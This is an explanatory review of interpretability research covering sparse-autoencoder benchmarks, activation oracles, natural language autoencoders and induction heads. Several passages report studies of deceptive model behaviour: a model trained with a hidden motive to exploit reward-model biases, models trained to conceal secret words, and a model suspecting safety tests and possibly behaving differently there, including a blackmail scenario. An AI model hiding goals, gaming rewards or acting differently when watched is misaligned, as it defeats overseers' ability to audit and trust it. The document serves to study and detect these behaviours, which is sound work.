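The published explanations can be wrong or incomplete. In one study of the indirect-object task in Pythia-160M, the researchers had labelled an attention head as attending to the previous word, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous word (or part of a word) got the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head may behave differently on the sentences used in the original study. Even so, an agent graded against the published explanation would lose marks for reporting the inconsistency, although its answer would be more careful.

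The agent may also have memorised the answers. When the researchers asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads by number and gave their functions. GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. The memorisation was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis and mostly avoided the original paper's terms. For another circuit, Claude showed no sign of having memorised the study but guessed an algorithm similar to the published one.

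To see how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy fell substantially only when more than 70% of the results were scrambled. So the agent can't have relied on memory alone, but its stable accuracy below that level could come either from memory or from an ability to reach correct answers from noisy results.

Comparing final answers also does not measure how the agent reached them. A simpler system scored about as well as the agent, although it wrote its descriptions in one pass from a fixed set of results and could not test its guesses.

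Haklay and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require known answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They scored groups of heads by whether swaps within a group did less damage than swaps between groups. Experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, while random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's average scores were in between, from −0.13 to 0.07. The check can test a claim that certain heads belong together, but two interchangeable heads could still both be described incorrectly.

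### An audit of the scores for sparse autoencoders

SAEs can't be checked against known correct answers either, so researchers compare new designs on indirect scores, most often those in a collection called SAEBench. Chanin audited six of these scores and recommends abandoning two.

The first test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), uses a separate probe for each class, such as each profession, and ablates the latents that matter most to one probe. With a good SAE, this should reduce the chosen probe's accuracy much more than the others'. The second, spurious correlation removal (SCR), uses a probe trained on deliberately biased data, for instance data in which every doctor is a man. It ablates the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. In both tests, the person running them chooses how many latents to ablate, usually ten.

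The audit first scored the same SAE five times, changing only the random seed of the test. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of √2 · s. Because s is estimated from only five runs, a difference has to exceed 2.78 times that, or about 3.93s, before one can be 95% confident that it isn't noise.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
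|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with five latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automatic labels | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents ablated | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents ablated | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. An increase from 0.09 to 0.15 after one run of each SAE is therefore not reliable evidence of an improvement.

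Chanin then tracked SAEs' scores during training, assuming that a quality score should rise as an SAE learns. With 500 latents ablated, both SCR and TPP fell. SCR also fell for two of four SAEs at its usual setting of ten ablated latents.

He also trained four variants of one design that differed in a single setting, the kind of comparison researchers usually make. He trained each variant three times, with a different random seed each time. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured how well the SAE rebuilt the activations. On several others, including SCR and TPP at some settings, a different variant scored best with each seed.

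A score could pass these checks and still measure the wrong thing, so the last part of the audit used artificial activations made from known features, as Korznikov and colleagues' experiment did. The audit used 16,384 features. Some form hierarchies, in which a specific feature can occur only along with a more general one, and some are far more common than others. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, using five designs and seven levels of sparsity. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, enough for a quarter of the features. He measured each SAE's true quality by pairing its latents with the known features and averaging the similarity of the pairs, then checked whether the SAEBench scores ranked the SAEs in the same order.

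TPP's ranking at its usual setting had almost no correlation with this measure (−0.03), and a correlation of −0.69 with a second measure, which tests whether latents fire at the right times. SCR did better at its usual setting, with a correlation of 0.65, but this fell to −0.64 with 500 latents ablated. Chanin also included a perfect SAE built from the known features, and SCR at its usual setting ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

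Probing scores did better, with correlations to the similarity measure mostly between 0.5 and 0.9 for features that the SAEs had the capacity to learn. But the scores have a ceiling: with 16 latents, nearly every SAE could detect single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

These artificial activations are sums of a few fixed directions, as SAEs assume the activations of language models are. SAEs should therefore do best on this data, which makes a score's failure here more convincing, but a score that passes might still be misleading on a real model. This part of the audit could not test automatic labelling, because artificial features have no meaning to put into words.

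### SAEs against ordinary classifiers

Testing on a real task doesn't require a list of true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 sets of texts with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether a named athlete plays basketball. The researchers trained probes to predict the labels from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a larger relative of Gemma-2-2B. The SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 latents whose activations differed most between the two answers, while ordinary probes used the model's activations directly. If latents correspond to concepts, SAE probes should need fewer examples and be less affected by misleading data.

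To avoid counting lucky wins, the researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to the options would help someone who tries several kinds of probe, picks the one that does best on a validation set, and uses it on new texts. With plenty of data, this person would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result would have been slightly worse than without them. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement when there were few examples or when one answer was much rarer than the other. When some of the training labels were wrong, they did worse on average than logistic regression, a standard simple classifier.

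SAE probes also often did worse on unfamiliar texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99, where guessing would score 0.5. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the latent did not respond to the French phrase, and its score fell to 0.64.

Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE probes were slightly better than ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues think this may have been because the ordinary probes in that comparison were weak. In their own tests, SAE probes beat ordinary ones on only 2.2% of datasets when both used just the end of each text. That rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, then fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also had a sensible way to use the whole text.

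A Google DeepMind team reported similar results in March 2025, in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The team tested how well probes detected harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes did better than SAE probes, especially on kinds of request absent from the training data, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority as a result.

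### SAEs against prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on two separate tasks, detection and steering, using 500 concepts taken from existing labels for SAE latents. For detection, each method had to distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. For steering, each method had to make Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B include the concept in its answers to unrelated instructions.

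A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5, and any zero rating makes the overall score zero.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
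| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | – | 0.615 |
| A direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means is a very simple method. It takes the average activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It needs labelled examples (144 per concept here), while an SAE needs none, but it beat the SAEs on both tasks.

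The detection gap has more to do with how the latents were labelled than with the SAEs themselves. When the researchers chose latents using labelled examples instead of the latents' existing labels, the same SAEs scored 0.917. So the SAEs usually contained a latent that could detect the concept, but the label was on a different one. The task was also easy, since counting words did almost as well. Poor labels don't explain the steering gap, because choosing latents by how well they detect a concept did not improve steering.

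Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was still unfair to SAEs. For tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball" in the sports forum, they looked for latents that fired often in posts with the tag and rarely in others, and checked that each latent could affect the model's output. On Gemma-2-9B, steering with the selected latents came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but was still worse than prompting.

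This is good evidence that some latents do what their labels suggest when someone turns them up. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches, so they were testing concepts that the SAE handled well. AxBench tested how well latents work when someone starts with a label and has to use the latent it belongs to. Jørgensen and Hansen also point out that prompting has an advantage because the model was trained to follow instructions. That is true, but someone who just wants the model to write about baseball has no reason to avoid prompting.

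### Jobs that suit a dictionary

An SAE should have an advantage when people don't know what they are looking for, or have no examples that separate it from something else. For instance, if every doctor in a dataset is a man, someone with an SAE whose latents are labelled can find the ones about gender and switch them off, without any examples of female doctors.

Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Marks and colleagues in which SAE features helped find and remove this kind of bias from a classifier. SCR is an automated test based on that method. Its failure in Chanin's audit shows that SCR ranks SAEs badly, but doesn't refute the original result. Between them, two other 2024 studies found undesirable features in a model trained to predict people's preferences and used SAE latents to stop a model from writing a certain kind of code when there were few labelled examples. Kantamneni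 and colleagues call these results promising but note that each covers a single example and that the quality of the comparisons varies.

The researchers did find some latents useful for spotting flaws in datasets. One latent fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known dataset had marked as grammatical. Three language models judged 1,000 sentences from the dataset, and their majority verdict disagreed with 25% of the labels. Another latent could partly distinguish AI-written texts from human ones, but it mainly responded to full stops. The AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so a classifier could do well by using only the last character.

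In both cases, the researchers later found that logistic regression could expose the same problem, so the advantage of SAE probes is smaller than it first seemed. SAE probes still take less work, because many latents already have labels on a public website, whereas with logistic regression someone has to run the classifier over a lot of text and look at what it responds to. The SAE probes were also considerably better than logistic regression on the sentences that the dataset had mislabelled.

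### The dispute over usefulness

Some critics see results like these as a reason to abandon the whole approach. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that years of work have produced little of practical use. They find this unsurprising because networks, like brains or the weather, are complex systems that nobody should expect to reduce to a short list of understandable parts. They would rather work from the top down, starting with patterns across many units that accompany a behaviour.

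AxBench only partly supports them. Difference in means, which works from the top down in this sense, beat SAEs, as did the direction trained for both detection and steering. But linear artificial tomography, from a 2023 paper that Hendrycks co-wrote, was worse than SAEs at steering and only slightly better at detection. None of these methods came close to prompting at steering the larger model. The comparisons are also of little use for judging the work on circuits, which mostly aims to explain a behaviour rather than produce it.

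Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition and was the senior researcher on the comparison with ordinary classifiers, draws a more moderate conclusion in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He doubts that interpretability will ever be reliable enough to guarantee that a model is safe, but thinks it is worth having as one safeguard among several. On this view, a method only has to catch some problems that the others miss, which average scores on 113 datasets can't measure. Casper and colleagues' experiment gives this view limited support. People did best when they saw the images from all nine methods together, but the improvement over the best single method was not statistically significant.

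Christopher Potts, who worked on AxBench, would rather judge each claim about interpretability separately than reach a verdict on the field. The steering results show why this helps. The claim that SAEs are a good way to control a language model is about usefulness, and it is wrong because prompting works better. "This latent makes the model write about baseball" is a claim about cause and effect, and claims like it are often true for the latents that Jørgensen and Hansen selected. They describe steering as controlled damage to a model, which makes it unsuitable for a product, but it can still be a good way to test what a latent does.

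## Descriptions of activations in plain language

A short label describes only one latent, and an SAE may have no latent for what a researcher wants to know about. Some researchers therefore train a language model, called the describer, to take in activations from the model under study, called the target, and write about them in ordinary sentences. The two main kinds of describer are activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, and natural language autoencoders, which describe activations without being given a question.

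### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer a wide range of questions about another model's activations. Their oracles are copies of the target with some further training. The oracle's prompt contains a row of placeholders and then a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" At each placeholder, a program adds one of the target's activations, v, to the oracle's own activation, h:

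h ← h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The rescaling makes the added part as long as h, so the oracle receives the direction of v but not its size.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions the target had received, such as to write formally. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In a third group, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

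The hardest tests used targets trained to keep a secret. In one, the target gives hints about a word, such as "moon", but never writes it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the target's internals. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrong and are not trained to express uncertainty.

### Natural language autoencoders

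Oracles need training questions with known answers, and for most of what goes on inside a model nobody has the answers. In May 2026, a team at Anthropic published a method that doesn't need them. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain, the method uses two more copies of the target. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average squared error

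L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the average error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstructor learns from its errors. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, becoming more likely to write the kinds of description that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation well. Before this stage, the team trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of texts, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In early runs without the summaries, some verbalizers began to write garbled text even as the FVE rose.

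### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

L does not measure whether a description is true. A verbalizer could write "cat" for every dog and "dog" for every cat. The reconstructor trains alongside it and would learn to undo the swap, so the reconstruction could be perfect even though every description was false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general point that reconstruction tests whether a description is enough to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly.

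Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor mostly relies on what the words mean rather than how the verbalizer arranges them. But the swapped descriptions would pass this test too, since a French translation of "cat" still means "cat". Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, adds a check that could expose the swap by scoring descriptions with a second reconstructor that was not trained alongside the verbalizer.

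Descriptions tend to mix useful information with false details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text about a performer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but they indicate that the text is giving someone's real name, and two of them end much like the right one. This information could well help a reconstructor.

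Training can also give no credit for a true description. In another of Lek and colleagues' examples, an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. Without a description, the reconstructor might predict "right". The squared error is then 0 if the true direction is right, 4 if it is left, and 2 if it is up or down, which averages 2. Given the correct description "horizontal", the reconstructor can still only predict "right" or "left". Either prediction has an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so the average is still 2, even though the description has halved the number of possible directions.

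Lek and colleagues therefore designed a reward that does give credit for narrowing down the possibilities. For the language model Gemma-3-12B, 61% of the resulting claims had no support in the text or contradicted it, compared with 78% under the ordinary reward. They also cite a July 2026 study by Zhang and Turner in which autoencoders with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well, but some produced more plausible descriptions than others.

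### Reading the activation or rebuilding the text

The main doubt about describers is that even a true description may reveal nothing about the target model beyond its input. A language model's activations preserve much of the text it has just processed. If the text is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the describer writes "Paris", it may have found "Paris" in the activations, or it may have found only "Eiffel Tower" and supplied the city from its own knowledge. Researchers call the second case text inversion.

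Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, showed that common tests could not rule out that descriptions of activations convey only what a model could work out from the input text. They used a forerunner of activation oracles to answer six kinds of question about the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, such as which currency a country uses. It was right 64% of the time on average, and so was the same language model when it saw the text but no activations. The researchers then trained a separate model to rebuild the text from the activations and gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary copy of Llama, which also scored 64%.

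A better test needs facts that the target has learned but that are in neither the text nor the describer. The researchers invented people, trained the target on their biographies, and asked the describer about their countries and favourite foods. When the traits fitted the names, such as a person with a Spanish-sounding name coming from Spain, the describer got 72% of the countries right. When the researchers shuffled the traits, it got 3% right. When they made up the traits too, it answered no questions correctly.

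They also tried the reverse, teaching the facts to the describer and not to the target. The describer then gave the taught answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the trait. With ten or fewer possible answers per trait, guessing could explain the lowest score but not the highest, so the describer's answers probably came from its own training.

Karvonen and colleagues answered with their own version of the shuffled test. Broader training raised accuracy from about 5% to 14% on open models, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These scores are low, but the facts may be hard to find by any method, since linear probes reached only about 25% in a related experiment by Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues.

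The secret-word game gives clearer evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) used twenty secret words and took activations from prompts such as "Hint me", which are the same whatever the word is. An oracle without the activations could be right at most 5% of the time. Four oracles answering in their own words were right 22% to 43% of the time, so they must have got information from the activations that was not in the text.

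Most models have no planted secret. For these, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) splits a model's written reasoning in two. Another language model then writes a question about the second part that should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but may be answerable from the model's activations on that text. How well this excludes text inversion depends on how well the question-writing model judges what is hard.

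Anthropic tested its autoencoder on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers during training. Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that an AI auditor using the autoencoder identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, without access to the data that had planted it. With other tools, it succeeded in less than 3%. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so it may have supplied the motive from its own weights. This may not matter for auditing, since the knowledge came from the target model either way. Some evidence also suggests that the activations mattered, because autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the scoring system.

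### False claims about the input

Claims about the text the target has read are much easier to check than claims about what it is "thinking". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract claims about the text from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the text itself. The verbalizer made false claims at a substantial rate, and the rate stayed roughly flat throughout training.

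The descriptions were more often right about the theme of a text than about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, one description correctly gave the subject as the records of the Joseon dynasty but named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words were also more likely to be true.

On average, deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The difference was too noisy for the reconstructor to be a reliable test of whether a single claim is false. This average difference also makes the flat error rate puzzling, because training should favour the claims that help reconstruction most.

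When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the share of false or unsupported material rose by up to 11 percentage points as reconstruction improved. In the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. The two studies used different targets and different judges, which may explain why the rate rose in Lek and colleagues' study but stayed flat in the other. Their measure is also strict, since a correct claim about what the target predicts will come next could count as unsupported.

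The same descriptions were still informative enough that a language model that saw only a description picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. Anthropic advises reading descriptions for their themes and confirming them by other methods. Its researchers did this when descriptions helped them trace Claude's tendency to answer some English prompts in other languages.

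### Editing a description to change the output

If a description is right about what the target is doing, editing it should change the target's behaviour in a predictable way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit", the word the model usually ends the second line with. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them.

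With strong enough steering, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, the rhyme did not change. The edit also contained the word "mouse", so steering may have made that word more likely without altering any plan.

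A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 was given a formula that rewarded even numbers and then asked for an odd number, and it almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised. Steering with this edit produced more odd numbers than steering in a random direction, although the edit didn't name any number. This is better evidence that the description had captured something the model used, but the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

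### Signs that a model suspects a test

Claude models sometimes write that a scenario looks like a safety test, and a model that suspects a test may behave differently than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to detect this suspicion when Opus 4.6 did not write it down. They described the activations at 50 random positions in each response and counted the response as test-aware if any description referred to a test.

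By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed signs of suspicion in 16% of responses in a test of destructive actions during coding, though it never voiced any suspicion there. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations with users.

Nobody can directly observe the model's awareness of being tested, so the team rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic and checked whether measured awareness fell as expected. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests, though several of the falls were small enough to be noise.

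This result fits the claim, but text inversion could also explain it. The rewriting removed exam-like wording, so a describer that only rebuilt the text would show the same fall. Steering is better evidence because it leaves the prompt unchanged. Adding a direction associated with being in a test raised measured awareness on all six tests the team tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness, so the descriptions do follow the activations. But the team had found that direction by comparing prompts that did and did not mention testing, so it may represent the topic of testing rather than a belief about the current conversation.

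The percentages depend on the number of positions sampled. If each of 50 descriptions had an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 40% of responses (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would count as test-aware. The low figure for real conversations shows that such mistakes are much rarer than 1%, but the researchers still recommend using the measure only for comparisons. The measure can also miss suspicion. In a scenario that gave Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer, it detected less awareness than the model expressed in writing.

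### Vague answers and misplaced confidence

Many of the oracles' answers are also too general to be wrong. Torrielli and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jakkli and colleagues in which about half of an oracle's free-form answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. Bauer and colleagues blame the training questions, because the activations probably don't contain the answers to many of them, so the oracle learns to guess or stay vague. New questions and several smaller changes raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. The new oracles gave more specific answers but still often made things up.

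Part of the trouble comes from how people read the answers. On one yes-or-no task, an oracle was right only half the time because it nearly always answered "no". But its probabilities contained useful information that its answers did not show, since it gave "yes" a higher probability for a true case than for a false one 83% of the time.

Torrielli and colleagues compared ways of judging how much to trust an oracle's answer, using 6,000 trials of the secret-word game for each oracle. The table shows results for the oracle for Qwen3-8B, an open model. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is ideal. The last column gives the chance that a right answer receives more confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

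| Source of the confidence | Right answers | Calibration error | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 41% | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Probability of the answer word | 41% | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 40% | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| Choosing from a list of the 20 words | 65% | 0.08 | 0.94 |

The confidence number that each of the four oracles wrote did not help to tell right answers from wrong ones. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time and was right in 22% of trials. Choosing from a list worked best because most wrong free answers were general words like "secret" or "password", which were not on the list. But someone looking for an unknown hidden goal has no such list, so agreement between repeated answers is the better guide. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, accuracy rose from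 47% to 94%, but they discarded about four fifths of the cases.

### Blind spots

Training an oracle on the model one wants to investigate can make the oracle less accurate. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained oracles on the activations of those versions. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for those trained on a model hiding the same word.

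The information still reached the oracle, since a probe could identify the word from the oracle's own activations. When the researchers removed the effect of the oracle's training from a group of middle layers, the right word became more probable again. The oracle may have failed to name the word because it was present throughout training, so it never helped the oracle tell one answer from another. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about the secret, and the experiments covered only one base model. Even so, an oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that the target doesn't represent it.

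### Whether a model explains itself best

Most describers start as copies of the model they describe, and some evidence suggests that this helps. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first appeared November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained several models to describe the SAE latents of Llama 3.1 8B. They then tested the models on new latents and on whole activations, which the training had not included.

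| Describer | Agreement with existing labels (0–100) | Score on whole activations (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the label of the most similar known latent | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The score on whole activations measures how well a description predicts which words excite the activation's direction. The target's own copy clearly beat the much larger and more capable 70B model. The close relative did just as well as the copy, so the advantage doesn't come from anything like self-knowledge. Much of it seems to come from compatible activations. A model of a different size needs a translation between its activations and the target's, and the 70B model improved a great deal when the researchers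 trained that translation beforehand.

The labels in this experiment came from automatic methods, so a describer that learned them perfectly would also have learned their mistakes. The researchers could compute the answers directly for two other tasks, which were predicting how the target's output would change if an activation were patched and how it would change if words were removed from the input. A copy of the target generally did better than other models on these tasks too.

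## What a model's trainers can check

Anyone with a copy of a finished network can run most of the tests described so far. The people or company that trained it, its trainers, also have the training data, the training code and usually a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. This suggests an argument that trainers can validate an interpretation better than outside analysts can:

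1. Several explanations often fit all the evidence that a finished network provides.
2. Some of these explanations have different implications for the network's past, such as what it saw in training or when it acquired an ability.
3. Trainers can check those implications, and outside analysts usually can't.
4. Trainers can also choose a design that makes a network easier to explain, and they know whether they have altered it to mislead people.
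5. Trainers can therefore rule out explanations that outside analysts can't.

The conclusion is only about what trainers are able to do. An explanation isn't right just because the trainers published it.

### Finding a cause in the training data

Trainers can search the training data for something that would have taught the network the suspected behaviour. This is especially useful for checking written descriptions of activations, which contain so many false claims that they need independent support.

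Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. The model's system card, Anthropic's report on its testing, gives an example. Someone in distress in the middle of the night wrote a message that began "Mom is sleeping in the next room and I'm sitting here drinking vodka", and the model replied in Russian.

The descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, though that word is the obvious explanation for why the model answered in Russian. At "next", the description included "the text opens with Russian", and at "sitting", it included "a user message in broken English, likely translated from Russian". An SAE latent for Russia also began to fire at "next". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later reported that the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

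The researchers then studied five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted the languages named in the descriptions. The descriptions repeatedly named the language of the eventual reply, long before the model wrote anything in it. They hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages, so the describer wasn't naming languages at random.

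The model seemed to be treating ordinary English as a translation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a mistake in the fine-tuning data, the example conversations that teach a model how to respond. Someone might have translated the prompts of Russian conversations into English but left the replies in Russian. The model could then have predicted the language of a reply only from traces of Russian in the English prompt, and might have learned to detect such traces everywhere. They later found training examples of this kind.

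Because the guess was specific and came before the discovery, a coincidence is less likely, although a large training set contains odd examples of many kinds. The discovery shows that a suitable cause existed, but to show that it produced the behaviour, someone would have to remove the examples, retrain the model and see whether the switching stopped. It is also unclear what the model had learned. The descriptions suggested a belief about the user's native language, but a model could predict the replies in these examples by detecting only that a text was translated and from which language.

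The team also traced a second oddity to training data. Opus 4.6 sometimes kept giving a wrong answer to a maths problem, such as 48, even though its working repeatedly gave 24. They had already suspected that the model had memorised problems with incorrect answers.

An outsider can sometimes guess such a cause. An early version of Claude Opus 4 occasionally referred to instructions from Jones Foods, a fictional company from a published experiment, when nobody in the conversation had mentioned it. Anyone who had read about the experiment could have recognised the name. Anthropic believes the model had trained on many of the transcripts released with that experiment, but an outsider could not have confirmed this. Some developers do publish their training data. Outsiders can search the data for EleutherAI's Pythia models as easily as the trainers can.

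### Watching an ability appear

Trainers can use checkpoints to see when each part of a network formed. A mechanism that formed long after an ability appeared can't have first produced that ability. Trainers can also repeat the training with one change to test whether two developments that happen together are connected.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) used both kinds of evidence to argue that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a language model's ability to use what came earlier in a text. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of whatever followed it. After a mention of "Mrs Dursley", for example, it makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs".

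The team measured in-context learning by comparing a model's predictions at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text (a token is a word or part of a word):

score = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

Here L is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A score of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, since e^0.4 ≈ 1.49.

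Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. The models' predictions also changed as expected. On a passage from *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs". A one-layer model developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

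The two developments might still have had a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the models might have learned at that point to combine the work of several layers, which would have made both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. A changed architecture helped to test this. To find the word that followed the last "Mrs", an induction head needs a record at "Dursley" that "Mrs" came before it, and normally a head in an earlier layer has to write that record. The researchers changed the key, the list of numbers by which a head recognises a word, so that it could include the previous word:

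k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the ordinary key for word j, and each head learns its own value of s between 0 and 1. With this change, a single layer is enough for induction. If induction heads produce in-context learning, one-layer models should now acquire it, and deeper models might acquire it sooner. Both predictions held. A one-layer model has no layers to combine, so its improvement is evidence against the common cause that the researchers had suggested.

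Ablations supported the same conclusion in small models. Removing induction heads from attention-only models eliminated almost all their in-context learning. The team did not ablate heads in its largest models, had only 15 checkpoints of each, and described the evidence there as correlational.

### A correction from outside

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested few-shot learning, a different ability that people also call in-context learning. In few-shot learning, a model sees several examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and has to apply the pattern to a new case. The study used ten examples per prompt and 12 public models with 70 million to 7 billion weights.

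They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task. To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correctly matched examples. The more this raised the probability of the right answer, the higher the head's function-vector score.

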